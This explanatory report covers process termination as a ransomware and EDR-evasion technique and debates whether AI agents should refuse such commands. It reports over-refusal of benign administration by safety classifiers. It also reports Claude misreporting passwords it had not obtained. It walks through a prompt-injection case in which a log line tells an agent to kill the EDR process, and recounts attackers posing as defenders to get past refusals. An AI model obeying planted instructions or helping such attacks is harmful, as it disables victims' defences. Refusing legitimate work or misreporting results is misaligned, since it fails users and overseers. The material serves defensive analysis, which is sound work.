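# Killing processes as an attack technique, and whether it justifies refusals by AI agents

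## What it means to kill a process, and who asks for it

Killing a process means having the operating system end a running program. Administrators do it every day, when a program hangs, a forgotten job uses up a server's memory, or they find malware. Attackers commonly kill security software that might stop them, and databases that hold files open, before they encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. Companies now let AI agents run commands on their servers, so either an administrator or an attacker can tell an agent to "kill the suspicious process". People who build and use these agents disagree about whether attackers' use of the technique is a good reason for an agent to refuse.

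### Processes, services and signals

A process is a running instance of a program. The operating system creates a process by loading the program's file from disk, assigning the process memory and an identifying number, and giving it processor time. A service is a process that the system keeps running in the background, such as a database or nightly backup software. Services usually start with the machine and keep running when nobody is logged in.

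On Linux, a user ends a process by sending it a signal, a short numbered message that the operating system delivers. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)*, a process can respond to most signals by taking the default action, ignoring the signal, or catching it with a handler, a function the programmer wrote for that purpose. SIGTERM is the ordinary request to close, and the `kill` command sends it unless the user names another signal. A well-written database catches SIGTERM, finishes what it is writing, closes its files and exits. A program that has hung may not respond to SIGTERM, so the user can send SIGKILL instead, which no process can catch, block or ignore. The operating system then ends the process immediately, which can leave data half-written. For this reason, *Signals*, a guide for users of the Bash command line, advises starting with the least dangerous signal.

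SIGSTOP suspends a process without ending it. The process keeps its memory and its place in the list of running programs but gets no processor time until SIGCONT resumes it. An administrator who is unsure what a process does can freeze it, investigate, and then resume it. Suspension also creates a problem for defenders, because a frozen security program still appears in the list but provides no protection.

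The Windows command `taskkill` can end any process, identified by number or name. According to Microsoft's *taskkill* reference, `/f` forces the process to end, `/t` also ends its child processes, and `/s` runs the command on another computer, where termination is always forced. The command also accepts filters, and one of Microsoft's examples ends every process numbered 1000 or higher. A single command can therefore close Notepad or end most of the processes on a machine.

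Stopping a service is a different operation from killing its process, because a supervisor stands in between. On most Linux systems the supervisor is systemd. When an administrator types `systemctl stop`, systemd runs whatever shutdown command the service has, or else sends SIGTERM, waits for a set time, and sends SIGKILL if the service is still there. It also registers that the stop was deliberate, and so it does not start the service again. (`net stop` is the everyday Windows equivalent.)

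That last point explains a lot of confusion about processes that "come back". By default, systemd does not restart a service that has stopped, but its manual recommends the `on-failure` setting for long-running services. Under that setting, systemd restarts a service killed with SIGKILL after a tenth of a second, unless the administrator has chosen another delay. It does not restart one that exited on SIGTERM, which it counts as a clean exit. Someone who force-kills a harmless service can therefore see it reappear almost at once under a new process ID, and may well mistake it for malware.

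Malware is sometimes set up to restart after it is killed. Both Linux and Windows can start programs on a schedule, so a malicious program scheduled to run every minute returns within a minute. Security people call this persistence, and it can also be achieved in other ways, such as a startup entry, a service of the malware's own, or a second process that watches the first and restarts it. Remediation, the removal of a fault or threat from a system, therefore rarely consists of one kill. Whoever does it also has to find and disable whatever starts the program, and deleting scheduled tasks and switching off services looks much more like sabotage than ending one process does.

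### Who may end what

Operating systems restrict which processes a user can end. According to the Linux manual page *kill(2)*, users can signal processes running under their own account, and only a privileged sender can signal anyone's. In practice the privileged sender is the administrator, whose account on Linux is called root. Windows makes a similar distinction, and the owner of a service can set its permissions so that only administrators may stop it. An AI agent has the permissions of the account it runs under, so an agent started as root can end nearly any process.

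Security software is the main exception to an administrator's power to kill processes. Most anti-malware products rely on a service that detects malware and fetches the latest virus definitions, and attackers target it because the protection fails when it stops. Since Windows 8.1, security vendors have been able to register this service as a protected one. According to Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services*, only code with the right signature can then load into the service, and unprotected processes cannot stop it, even when an administrator runs them. To update the product, the vendor's installer has to signal the service to stop itself.

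Other software cannot get the same protection against anti-malware software. In *How can I make sure the anti-malware software doesn’t terminate my custom service?*, Microsoft's Raymond Chen (2026) answered a customer who had written a service for Windows servers and wanted to prevent users from terminating it with the anti-malware software. Chen replied that Windows offers no such protection because malware would use it too. Anti-malware software has components in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and even where it cannot end a process, it can deny that process any processor time. The customer could only ask the security vendors for an exemption, at the risk that real malware would pose as the exempt service.

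### What runs on the servers

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that most larger companies now put on their computers. It records activity on the machine (which process started which, what each one read or contacted), reports it to a central console, and routinely blocks or kills processes that look malicious. Vendors call the part that sits on each machine an agent, a term unrelated to AI agents.

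Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. A cryptominer is a program that uses a processor to earn cryptocurrency. Many people run one on their own hardware, but attackers also install them on other people's servers, where the usual signs are a processor at full load and an unfamiliar name at the top of the process list.

In this report, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model takes in a task and writes a command, a surrounding program runs the command and returns the output, and the model then writes another command or finishes. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. People use these agents mostly to write software, but an agent that can run shell commands can also find and kill the processes slowing down a server.

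### Three ways for an agent not to act

When someone tells an agent to end a process and the agent leaves it running, there are three possible causes, and people tend to call all of them "refusal."

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a model may decline to help, either at the start or partway through the job. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which covers GPT-5.3-Codex, gives credential theft as an example of what the company trains the model to refuse.

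A safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens the conversation, can block it or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 flag a potentially higher-risk offensive security request, the older Opus 4.8 may take over. The examples given are exploit generation, vulnerability scanning of compiled programs, and penetration testing, meaning authorised attempts to break in. Ending a process is not among them, although the list may not be complete. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an administrator who has typed nothing alarming could in principle trigger one by giving the agent a log full of malware.

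Rerouting a request to a weaker model matters less for this kind of task than for most, because ending a process takes so little capability that the weaker model may still do it. An outright block is more likely to stop the task. Developers who use Anthropic's models through its programming interface have to turn the fallback on themselves, and without it a blocked request comes back as a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that resending the request does not help, because the offending content is still in the conversation. An agent working unattended may therefore stop there. The guide also notes that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals are both labelled "refusal", with a further field to show which classifier fired, so anyone who counts refusals from the label alone will mix the two.

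The permission system, which is part of the program surrounding the model, may also stop the command. In Claude Code, it consists of rules that deny a command, require the user's approval, or allow it, in that order of precedence. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so persuading the model does not change them. But the rules match the text of a command, so a rule against commands that begin with `kill` does not catch the same program when the agent calls it by its full path.

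How often a human sees the command depends on the mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. In auto mode, the starting setting on several of the paid plans, a second model reviews the actions instead, and Anthropic says it blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Documentation that Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog says it also blocks actions that go beyond the scope of the task. This second model is also a classifier, but it belongs with the permission system because it compares an action with what the user asked for, while a safety classifier looks for dangerous subjects.

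If the agent runs the command and the operating system rejects it for lack of privileges, the agent has not refused in any of these senses.

### Four requests

Four requests will serve as test cases. The commands are for Windows, and the process numbers are invented. Linux versions would look just as similar to one another.

| | What the user asks for | What the agent would type |
|---|---|---|
| A | End an unknown program that is using all the CPU | `taskkill /f /pid 4312` |
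| B | End a suspicious process, which turns out to be the EDR agent | `taskkill /f /pid 2208` |
| C | Stop the database and backup services on one server | `net stop MSSQLSERVER`, then the same for the backup service |
| D | Stop the same services on every server | The commands from C, repeated for each server on a list |

The commands in rows A and B differ by a number. The agent has to look up which process the number refers to, which it can do without changing anything. Rows C and D use the same commands but send them to different numbers of machines. Attackers use these ordinary commands too. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. Its entry *Service Stop* (2019) lists ransomware that runs `taskkill` and `net stop`, in one case using the exact line in row C.

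Each request could be honest or hostile. The program in A may be a stuck report or a cryptominer, but ATT&CK also records malware that ends an existing process to make room for its own. The user in B may not recognise the name of the company's EDR product, or may know exactly what it is. Databases often block changes to their files while running, so administrators stop them before some maintenance, and MITRE says attackers stop them before encryption for the same reason. Even D can be routine, for example before a planned power cut or a move to another data centre.

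Requests like these are dual-use, meaning they can serve attack or defence depending on who makes them and what they target. OpenAI applies the term to cyber capabilities as a whole. Too much caution about dual-use requests leads to over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a Scale AI study, Campbell (2026) argues that defensive work often looks exactly like offence on the surface, and one of his examples is disabling persistence after a break-in. His evidence covers defensive security work in general. No known study separately measures how often models refuse to kill processes.

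Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic says that, out of caution, the safeguards on its model Fable 5 block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. An agent over-refuses if it turns down A when an administrator has a stuck report. Turning down D is also over-refusal if the data centre is about to lose power, but it is right if a stranger is using the administrator's password.

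## How attackers disable security software and stop services

People who disagree about refusals mostly agree on what attackers do. Most of the examples in MITRE's entry on stopping services involve ransomware gangs, which usually end processes after gaining control of a machine and before encrypting its files.

Many ransomware gangs rent out their software, which the security industry calls ransomware as a service. ESET, a Slovak security company that published a study of these gangs' tools in March 2026, distinguishes operators from affiliates. Operators write the encryptor, the program that encrypts the victim's files, and keep the decryption keys. They charge a monthly fee or take a share of the ransom, typically 5–20%. Affiliates rent the encryptor, run it on the victim's network and copy out data to use as further leverage.

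### From administrator rights to encryption

The Gentlemen, a gang that opened its service to affiliates in September 2025, follows the usual order. By April 2026 it had claimed more than 320 victims, according to Check Point Research's *DFIR Report* (2026). Microsoft's *The Gentlemen ransomware* (2026) takes the gang's Windows encryptor apart and finds these steps:

1. The affiliate starts the encryptor from an administrator's account. It can then relaunch itself as SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for its own work.
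2. It turns off real-time monitoring in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus that comes with Windows, and tells Defender to ignore both the encryptor and the whole C: drive.
3. It deletes the snapshots that Windows keeps for restoring files, and clears the event logs that an investigator would read.
4. It ends a long list of processes, then disables and stops a long list of services.
5. It encrypts the files.

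Encryption, the last step, can be quick because the encryptor fully encrypts only small files. In files over 1 MB, it encrypts three pieces, which together make up about 27% of the file by default and less than 1% at the fastest setting. Either amount is enough to make a database unusable. Microsoft doesn't say how long encryption takes, but a defender who notices the stopped services probably has little time to react.

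ESET describes the same order for ransomware in general, except that a separate tool usually disables the security software just before the encryptor starts, and says that encryptors now focus on encryption alone. The Gentlemen's encryptor doesn't fit that description well, because it turns off Defender and targets other security products itself, even though the gang also gives its affiliates separate tools for this.

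### Why they stop databases, virtual machines and backups

A running database can block changes to its files, so ransomware that leaves it running may fail to encrypt the data the victim would pay most to recover. MITRE's entry T1489 lists many examples of programs that stop services. WannaCry, the worm that spread around the world in 2017, tried to end mail and database processes so that it could encrypt their data. Ragnar Locker stopped business applications and databases to release their file locks. RobbinHood stops 181 Windows services before it begins encrypting, and Conti stops up to 146.

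Ordinary desktop programs lock files too. The Gentlemen's list includes Word, Excel, Outlook, Notepad and accounting software. Royal, another ransomware program, can shut down whichever applications are using the files it is about to encrypt, so it doesn't depend on a list for this.

Companies often run dozens of virtual machines on one physical computer. Each machine's disk is a large file that can hold an entire server and stays locked while the machine runs. MITRE records several ransomware programs that shut the machines down before encrypting the files, among them Akira's second version, BlackCat and Cheerscrypt. The command alone would look like an administrator switching off virtual machines, as also happens before a hardware upgrade.

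Attackers target backup software because it locks files, as databases do, and because it lets victims recover without paying. Stopping a backup service only prevents new backups, and an administrator can restart it in seconds. To rule out recovery, attackers also have to delete the existing backups. In one attack, the Gunra gang deleted backups and archives at both the victim's main data centre and its disaster recovery site, according to *CISA, FBI, Release Advisory on Gunra Ransomware*.

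According to Microsoft, attackers also stop security software and remote access tools to hinder the response. Without remote access, responders may have to travel to the machine.

Sometimes stopping a service is itself the damage. MITRE reports that the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, stopped a victim's mail service to make its mail inaccessible. Olympic Destroyer, malware aimed at the 2018 Winter Olympics, disabled every service on the computers it reached. Attacks like these come with no ransom note and may not involve encryption, so a defender who waits for encrypted files as proof of an attack may never see any.

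The order also varies. iimp0ster's *Ransomware Service Manipulation*, a pseudonymous guide to detecting these attacks, claims that every observed ransomware family stops services before encrypting. According to MITRE, however, Pay2Key can stop the database service at the end of the encryption process to release the files that the service still holds. The general pattern is well supported and has a good technical reason behind it, but some attackers depart from it.

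### Tools for ending security software

Security software is harder to end than a database, because Windows can protect it even from administrators. Attackers get around this with EDR killers, tools for ending, freezing or cutting off security software. ESET tracked almost 90 of them in active use, by gangs of every size:

| Kind of EDR killer | Number | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable-driver tools | 54 | Install a legitimate but flawed driver and end processes through it |
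| Anti-rootkits and other free software | 15 | Use the tool's own power to end protected processes |
| Scripts | 7 | Run the system's built-in administrative commands |

The three groups add up to 76. ESET doesn't break down the rest, though it describes a smaller, growing class of tools that need no driver.

A driver is software that runs in the kernel, usually to let the operating system work with a device. In a vulnerable-driver attack, or BYOVD ("bring your own vulnerable driver"), the attacker installs a genuine driver that has a flaw, then exploits the flaw to end the security software's processes. The driver acts with the kernel's privileges, so the protection around the anti-malware service doesn't help. The 54 tools share only 35 drivers because unrelated attackers often choose the same one. Attackers can switch to another driver when one stops working.

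ESET recommends blocking known bad drivers from loading, but this has limits. Some companies need the same drivers for legitimate software. Attackers also alter drivers without invalidating the signature, and ESET cites Check Point research that found more than 2,500 such variants of one driver. By the time an affiliate installs a driver, he usually has high privileges and is seconds away from starting the encryptor. If one tool fails, he tries another, and the Warlock gang has used dozens in a single intrusion.

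The scripts are the part of ESET's study closest to what an AI agent would type. They tamper with security products through the same built-in commands that administrators use, and ESET associates them mostly with low-skill attackers and common malware. Some restart the computer in Safe Mode, in which Windows loads few programs and usually no security software. Attackers rarely do this because a restart is conspicuous and may go wrong. Built-in commands are a crude way to end security software, but the Gentlemen's encryptor still relies on them in 2026 to stop databases and backups, which lack the protections that security software has against being stopped.

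Some of the newer tools freeze the security software. Others block its network connection, so it keeps monitoring the machine but can't report what it detects. ESET says ransomware gangs adopted these tools within days of publication. Neither kind tampers with the kernel, and because neither kills any process, a check that the security process is still running would miss both. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) recommends verifying instead that every computer with security software is reporting to the central console.

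### Why affiliates don't just hide the encryptor

ESET gives several reasons why ransomware gangs attack security software instead of disguising their encryptors. Gangs frequently produce new versions of their encryptors, and they would have to disguise each one and test it against the products on the market. A running encryptor is also very hard to hide, whatever its code looks like, because it has to change a huge number of files in a short time. And security products have several layers, so a disguised program that passes the first may still be caught by another. An EDR killer disables all the layers at once and works with any encryptor.

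Tools that kill security software are also cheap. Most attackers take a publicly available demonstration, change its messages or rewrite it in another programming language, and leave the driver exploit unchanged. Others buy a tool. Sellers who disclose prices charge hundreds to thousands of dollars, and their products include features for customers who don't understand how they work. ESET suspects that AI helped write some of these tools.

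Affiliates generally choose and obtain these tools themselves. In March 2026, ESET knew of one ransomware service, RansomHub, whose operators had supplied their own tool for killing security software. RansomHub had already shut down by then, but its tool remained in use. *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026), a briefing from MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among American state and local governments, cites reports that at least eight ransomware groups had used the tool.

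The Gentlemen gang also supplies EDR killers to its affiliates. ESET had suspected this since February, and a leak of the gang's internal data in May confirmed it by showing the leader discussing how he maintained the tools and provided them to affiliates. ESET's *Killing me gently*, published in June, describes at least eight variants of the gang's main tool, which ESET named GentleKiller. Each variant abuses a different driver and poses as a different legitimate product, such as antivirus software or a video game's anti-cheat program. GentleKiller kills its target processes in a loop, so a security product that restarts is soon killed again. The gang has added new driver exploits to its tools within days of their publication.

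GentleKiller targets more than 400 processes belonging to 48 security products, according to Help Net Security's *GentleKiller targets more than 400 security processes across 48 products* (2026). Both figures come from ESET's table of process names. The product count is less certain because ESET used AI to match the names to products, and it acknowledges that the result may contain minor inconsistencies. Not every version of the tool targets the full list, but the list covers most of the well-known security vendors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Sophos and ESET itself, so a company can't expect to escape by picking a less common product.

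### How MITRE classifies the two techniques

MITRE's ATT&CK lists stopping services and disabling security tools as separate techniques. Service Stop is T1489, under Impact, the heading for techniques that damage or interrupt systems. Disabling security tools has been T1685 since April 2026. Before that it was T1562.001, under Defense Evasion, a heading that MITRE split that month into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as its *Updates* (2026) explains. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* adds that T1685 absorbed two related entries. Many documents still use the old number, including ESET's March study.

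The division separates attackers who hide from attackers who break the defences. MITRE describes the aim of Defense Impairment as leaving defenders unable to "see or trust what's happening". Exploiting a flaw to end a security process now also has its own entry. MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop this technique because it abuses system features.

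The two techniques overlap. A single list of services, like the one in the Gentlemen's encryptor, can contain both a database and an antivirus product, and ESET assigns EDR killers to both techniques. The distinction still helps when considering requests to an AI agent. Stopping a database interrupts the business at once and its users will complain, whereas users wouldn't notice that security software had stopped, and its absence makes the attacker's next steps easier.

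### Repair tools that became attack tools

ESET's finding about anti-rootkits bears most directly on the question of refusals. A rootkit is malware that hides by altering the kernel's records, for example so that its process doesn't appear in any list. Rootkits were common before Microsoft began enforcing driver signing, and security specialists wrote anti-rootkits to find and remove them. Such a tool needs high privileges and its own driver to end a process that the kernel is hiding, which in effect means it needs more power over the machine than the malware has.

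Anti-rootkits can end security software just as easily as other protected processes. Many have a simple window in which the user selects a process and ends it, so an affiliate with little technical skill can use one without writing any code. ESET concludes that legitimate remediation tools have become "convenient EDR killers when misused". MITRE's entry on disabling security tools reports that Agrius, an attack group, used the driver from a public anti-rootkit to stop and remove selected security processes, and that the Play ransomware group has disabled antivirus software with several tools of this kind.

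Attackers did not have to modify the tools to do any of this. The anti-rootkit works as its author intended, and whether it repairs or sabotages a system depends on which process the user selects and whether the user has a legitimate reason to end it. Raymond Chen's customer raised the same problem, but wanted protection from anti-malware software rather than a way to end it. An AI agent that runs as administrator and ends any process on request is much like an anti-rootkit, except that it can examine the process first.

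ESET's figures don't show how common the abuse is compared with legitimate use. The count of 15 covers "anti-rootkits or other freely available software", so an unknown number of the 15 aren't repair tools. It also counts each tool once, so a tool that one gang tried once counts as much as one that many gangs use every week. It is unknown how many administrators still run anti-rootkits for their original purpose, but the number is probably small because rootkits have become rare.

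MITRE advises organisations to control which programs may run, and specifically mentions rootkit removal tools they haven't approved. These tools remain legal and available. A company that needs one can approve it for a particular job, while security software elsewhere can flag it as a warning sign.

### Cryptominers and their rivals

Malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's servers often kills the processes of rival miners. Attackers earn in proportion to the processor time their miner gets, so a second miner on the same server reduces their income. Neither of MITRE's two entries lists a case of this. The closest example is the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked devices, whose operators used scripts to remove security tools and tools left by other botnets.

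MITRE records cryptocurrency miners and mining groups disabling tools that might expose them. TeamTNT, a group known for mining on hijacked cloud servers, disabled and uninstalled the monitoring agents of Alibaba, Tencent and BMC. These agents do for a cloud server roughly what EDR does for an office computer. OSAMiner, which infects Macs, looks for and kills Activity Monitor, the program a user would open to see what was using the processor.

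Killing a rival's cryptominer is the hardest case to tell from an honest repair, because an administrator and an attacker would both end the same unwanted program that was using up the processor. The removal alone does the server's owner no harm, but the attacker does it to make room for his own miner, which he installs next.

### What defenders' alarms make of it

Companies log what happens on their computers and run detection rules on the logs. These rules are short searches that raise an alert when a pattern appears. The people who write them decide how suspicious a stopped service is, and usually note which routine work will cause false alarms.

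Splunk's *Windows Security And Backup Services Stop* looks for specific services by name. Elastic's *High Number of Process and/or Service Terminations* counts commands regardless of what they target. The guide by iimp0ster offers three levels of search, from a broad one that returns many results to a narrow one meant for urgent alerts.

| Rule | What sets it off | Legitimate causes, according to its author |
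|---|---|---|
| Splunk | One stop of a service whose name matches a list of security, backup and database terms | Administrators' work, installing updates |
| Elastic | Ten commands to stop, suspend or delete on one machine within minutes | "unlikely to happen legitimately" |
| iimp0ster, broad | One security or backup service stopping | Reboots, product updates, maintenance, backup software that stops between jobs (high false-alarm rate) |
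| iimp0ster, middle | Three such services stopping within five minutes, or one that someone stops and then disables or deletes within a minute | Planned maintenance, upgrades, retiring a server (medium rate) |
| iimp0ster, narrow | Five or more services stopping within ten minutes, with an attempt to delete one | Authorised removal or upgrade of a security product (low rate) |

Splunk and Elastic seem to disagree about whether this activity is normal because their rules measure different things. Splunk's rule has no minimum number, so a single backup service stopping for an update is enough to trigger it, and Splunk ships the rule switched off. Elastic's rule needs ten commands and looks only for certain built-in Windows tools, so a reboot or a backup program finishing its work doesn't count, but an administrator's script that stops a dozen services before an upgrade would. Elastic's *High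 Number of Process Terminations* (2022) applies the same threshold of ten to Linux.

Because Elastic's rule counts terminations, it treats ten hung browser windows that a technician ends one by one from the command line the same as ten backup services, and it misses the loss of a single EDR agent. It would also miss requests C and D from the earlier table. Each stops two services per server, so if the commands run on the servers themselves, the count on each machine stays at two however many servers are on the list. Splunk's rule would catch both requests, but it would also flag every administrator who does the same thing for maintenance.

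A list of names has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to keep it up to date. Splunk's has held up fairly well so far. The analyses Splunk cites date from 2021 and 2022 and concern two other gangs, but many of the less familiar names in its rule also appear in the Gentlemen's list, evidently because ransomware authors copy from one another.

As described, the narrow rule in iimp0ster's guide also checks whether a service is disabled or deleted, so it doesn't depend on numbers or names alone. Windows can restart a service that stops unexpectedly, so an attacker who wants it to stay down has to disable or delete it. Someone doing maintenance wants the service back afterwards and has less reason to do either. This is probably the best single clue in any of the rules, but it isn't proof, because retiring a server or replacing a security product also involves deleting services. The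 code published for the narrow rule is cruder than its description. It matches commands that stop or delete one particular vendor's service, whatever else is happening on the machine.

None of the three sources gives a measured false-alarm rate. The high, medium and low ratings are one author's judgement, and Elastic's remark about legitimate activity is also an opinion. The sources do suggest that a stopped security or backup service is an everyday event, and that a rapid series of stops followed by deletions is much less common.

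The rules can be wrong more often than a refusing agent can before they become a hindrance, because an alert doesn't stop the command. The administrator can carry on with the upgrade while an analyst investigates. Elastic's instructions for the analyst include examining the program that issued the command, considering whether the account should be doing this kind of work, checking whether any files have been encrypted, and asking the account's owner whether he knows about the activity.

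## The case for caution

An agent told to "kill the suspicious process" usually can't tell who is behind the instruction. People who favour caution therefore argue that a developer should block techniques that help attackers much more than defenders by default, and accept that some honest users will lose out. Anthropic makes this argument at length in a post about the safety classifiers on its Fable 5 model. It concedes that every security capability has some defensive use, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, including defence evasion. It prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and are so common in real attacks.

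### Three ways a harmful request arrives

The most obvious source of a harmful request is a malicious user. He may have opened his own account with the developer, or broken into a company where an agent was already running. Either way, he types the request himself and can add any explanation he likes.

An attacker who steals an account also gains its owner's good reputation. With an administrator's password, the attacker can use the company's own agent and all its permissions. The documented cases mostly involve API keys, which programs use like passwords to access a paid model. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long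 campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed his traffic with that of their owners. Anthropic lists "cover" among the things a thief gains, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. If a developer relaxes its rules for customers with a clean record, anyone who steals such a customer's key benefits too.

The remaining route is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it. A language model takes in its instructions and the contents of the files it opens as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts are instructions. Outsiders can write to many of the places an agent looks. Web servers log the text that each visitor's browser sends to identify itself, and a visitor can put instructions there. Many companies let anyone with an email address open a support ticket. Security alerts quote file names that the attacker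 chose.

Suppose an administrator asks an AI agent why a server is slow. The agent opens a log and finds a line that looks like an instruction from the IT department to end process 2208, described as a known fault, before any further diagnosis. In the earlier table, process 2208 was the EDR agent. The administrator is honest, has logged in properly and has asked for something harmless, so no check on his identity or intentions would raise a concern. But the AI agent runs commands with his privileges, which the attacker may not have. An attacker who could only add a line to a log can therefore use the AI agent to stop a service, and the agent is more useful to the attacker the more it is allowed to do.

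At least one criminal has successfully used injected instructions against a live system. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, who planted them in an AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained the credentials it held. He didn't shut anything down, so the case shows that the method can work, but not that it has been used against security software. Models are also getting harder to fool this way. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of planted instructions, though that is far from saying it can't be fooled.

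### Attackers who pose as defenders

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented deception. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. Its investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. They estimate that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

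Anthropic trains Claude to avoid taking part in attacks, so the operators had to persuade it to help. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said the model was helping with defensive testing. They also broke the attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of the model, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and no instance had information about the whole attack. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

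This is worrying for anyone deciding how an agent should treat `net stop`, because stopping a backup service is a smaller and more ordinary request than most of what GTG-1002 asked for, and "I'm testing our recovery plan" is an easier story to tell. But if each step looks innocent, refusing suspicious-looking steps won't catch the attack either. The pattern of activity over time exposed GTG-1002. The account also comes only from the company whose model the group misused, and it doesn't mention anyone ending security software. Claude was unreliable too. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check its results.

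Hackers reportedly used a similar story in August 2026. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), they convinced the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used the agent to attack seven companies. Mediasat mentions this in passing and gives no source, so it is much weaker evidence than the GTG-1002 case.

Sometimes an attacker's cover story is partly true. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties (rewards companies pay to people who report flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. A member of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, had interned at one security company and was interviewing at another. Either of them might have passed a background check.

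Newer models do not necessarily see through false claims of authorisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted users. In the tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than the older Opus 5 did, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the model alone.

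### What attackers ask models to do to security software

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the only large count. Guru, Moix and Klein matched the activity of 832 accounts, which Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. In 54.8% of the accounts, people had used AI to bypass, disable or tamper with security tools on computers.

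That figure covers far more than killing processes. It also includes programs that slip past an antivirus scan without ending it. The 832 accounts aren't a random sample, since the researchers chose ones with enough detail to classify. Most of the help came early in an attack. The most common use was developing tools, mainly malware, which 69% of the accounts did. Actions under Impact, the MITRE category that includes stopping services, made up 2.8% of everything the researchers recorded. So attackers often want a model's help against security software, but they seem to want code they can use later more than an agent that runs `taskkill` on a victim's machine. No known study counts requests to end a process separately.

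The 2026 case studies support the same conclusion. None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report describes an agent ending a security process. The closest is GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage. Its malware froze security updates on victims' machines, so the antivirus kept running without the information it needed to recognise new threats. The group's agents also checked whether security products had detected its tools and rebuilt the detected ones. GTG-10007 looked for unknown flaws in a major security product and found several. The French-speaking hacktivist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the system.

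All of these do more lasting damage than killing a single process. A cautious developer could reasonably reply that the report covers only the most notable cases, so it would leave out an attacker who stops a backup service with a one-line command.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Section 3.2 of the Anthropic system card describes how requests to Fable 5.1 are screened. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text), checks all traffic and flags whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained for the purpose, then reads the flagged conversation, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated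 by its automated testers. It weighted the examples towards long agentic tasks because it expects widespread abuse to come through them.

Using two stages presumably saves money, since only a fraction of the traffic needs the larger model. One reason to keep the decision outside the model that does the work is that training that model to be more useful to defenders may also make it more useful to attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest. This is only one result, but it is consistent with that possibility. A separate classifier lets the developer adjust the refusals without retraining the model.

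Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for its classifiers:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading antivirus or EDR, sabotaging data or processes | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Mostly allow, but block a large fraction |
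| Benign | IT administration, incident response, setting up EDR | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic sets the classifier to block more than the requests it wants to stop, so it expects some mistakes. It calls this extra range a safety margin, and a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In the system card, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin because of its stronger cyber capabilities, while the company works on making the classifiers harder to trick and less prone to false alarms. It admits that Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger more often than Opus 5's and will keep blocking some benign work in the meantime. Opus 5.5 also has what Anthropic calls a temporarily wider margin.

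The margin affects work related to process termination. Anthropic's post counts reverse-engineering malware as benign, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, warns ordinary users that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Someone trying to find out what a process is before ending it may be analyzing malware.

Anthropic's other reason for the safeguards is that they allow it to offer Fable to all users, according to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). If that is right, an administrator whom Fable blocks should compare his position with having no access to Fable, rather than with having Fable without classifiers. This is a good argument as long as the classifiers do stop attackers, but if nobody checks that they do, a developer could use it to excuse almost any number of false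 alarms.

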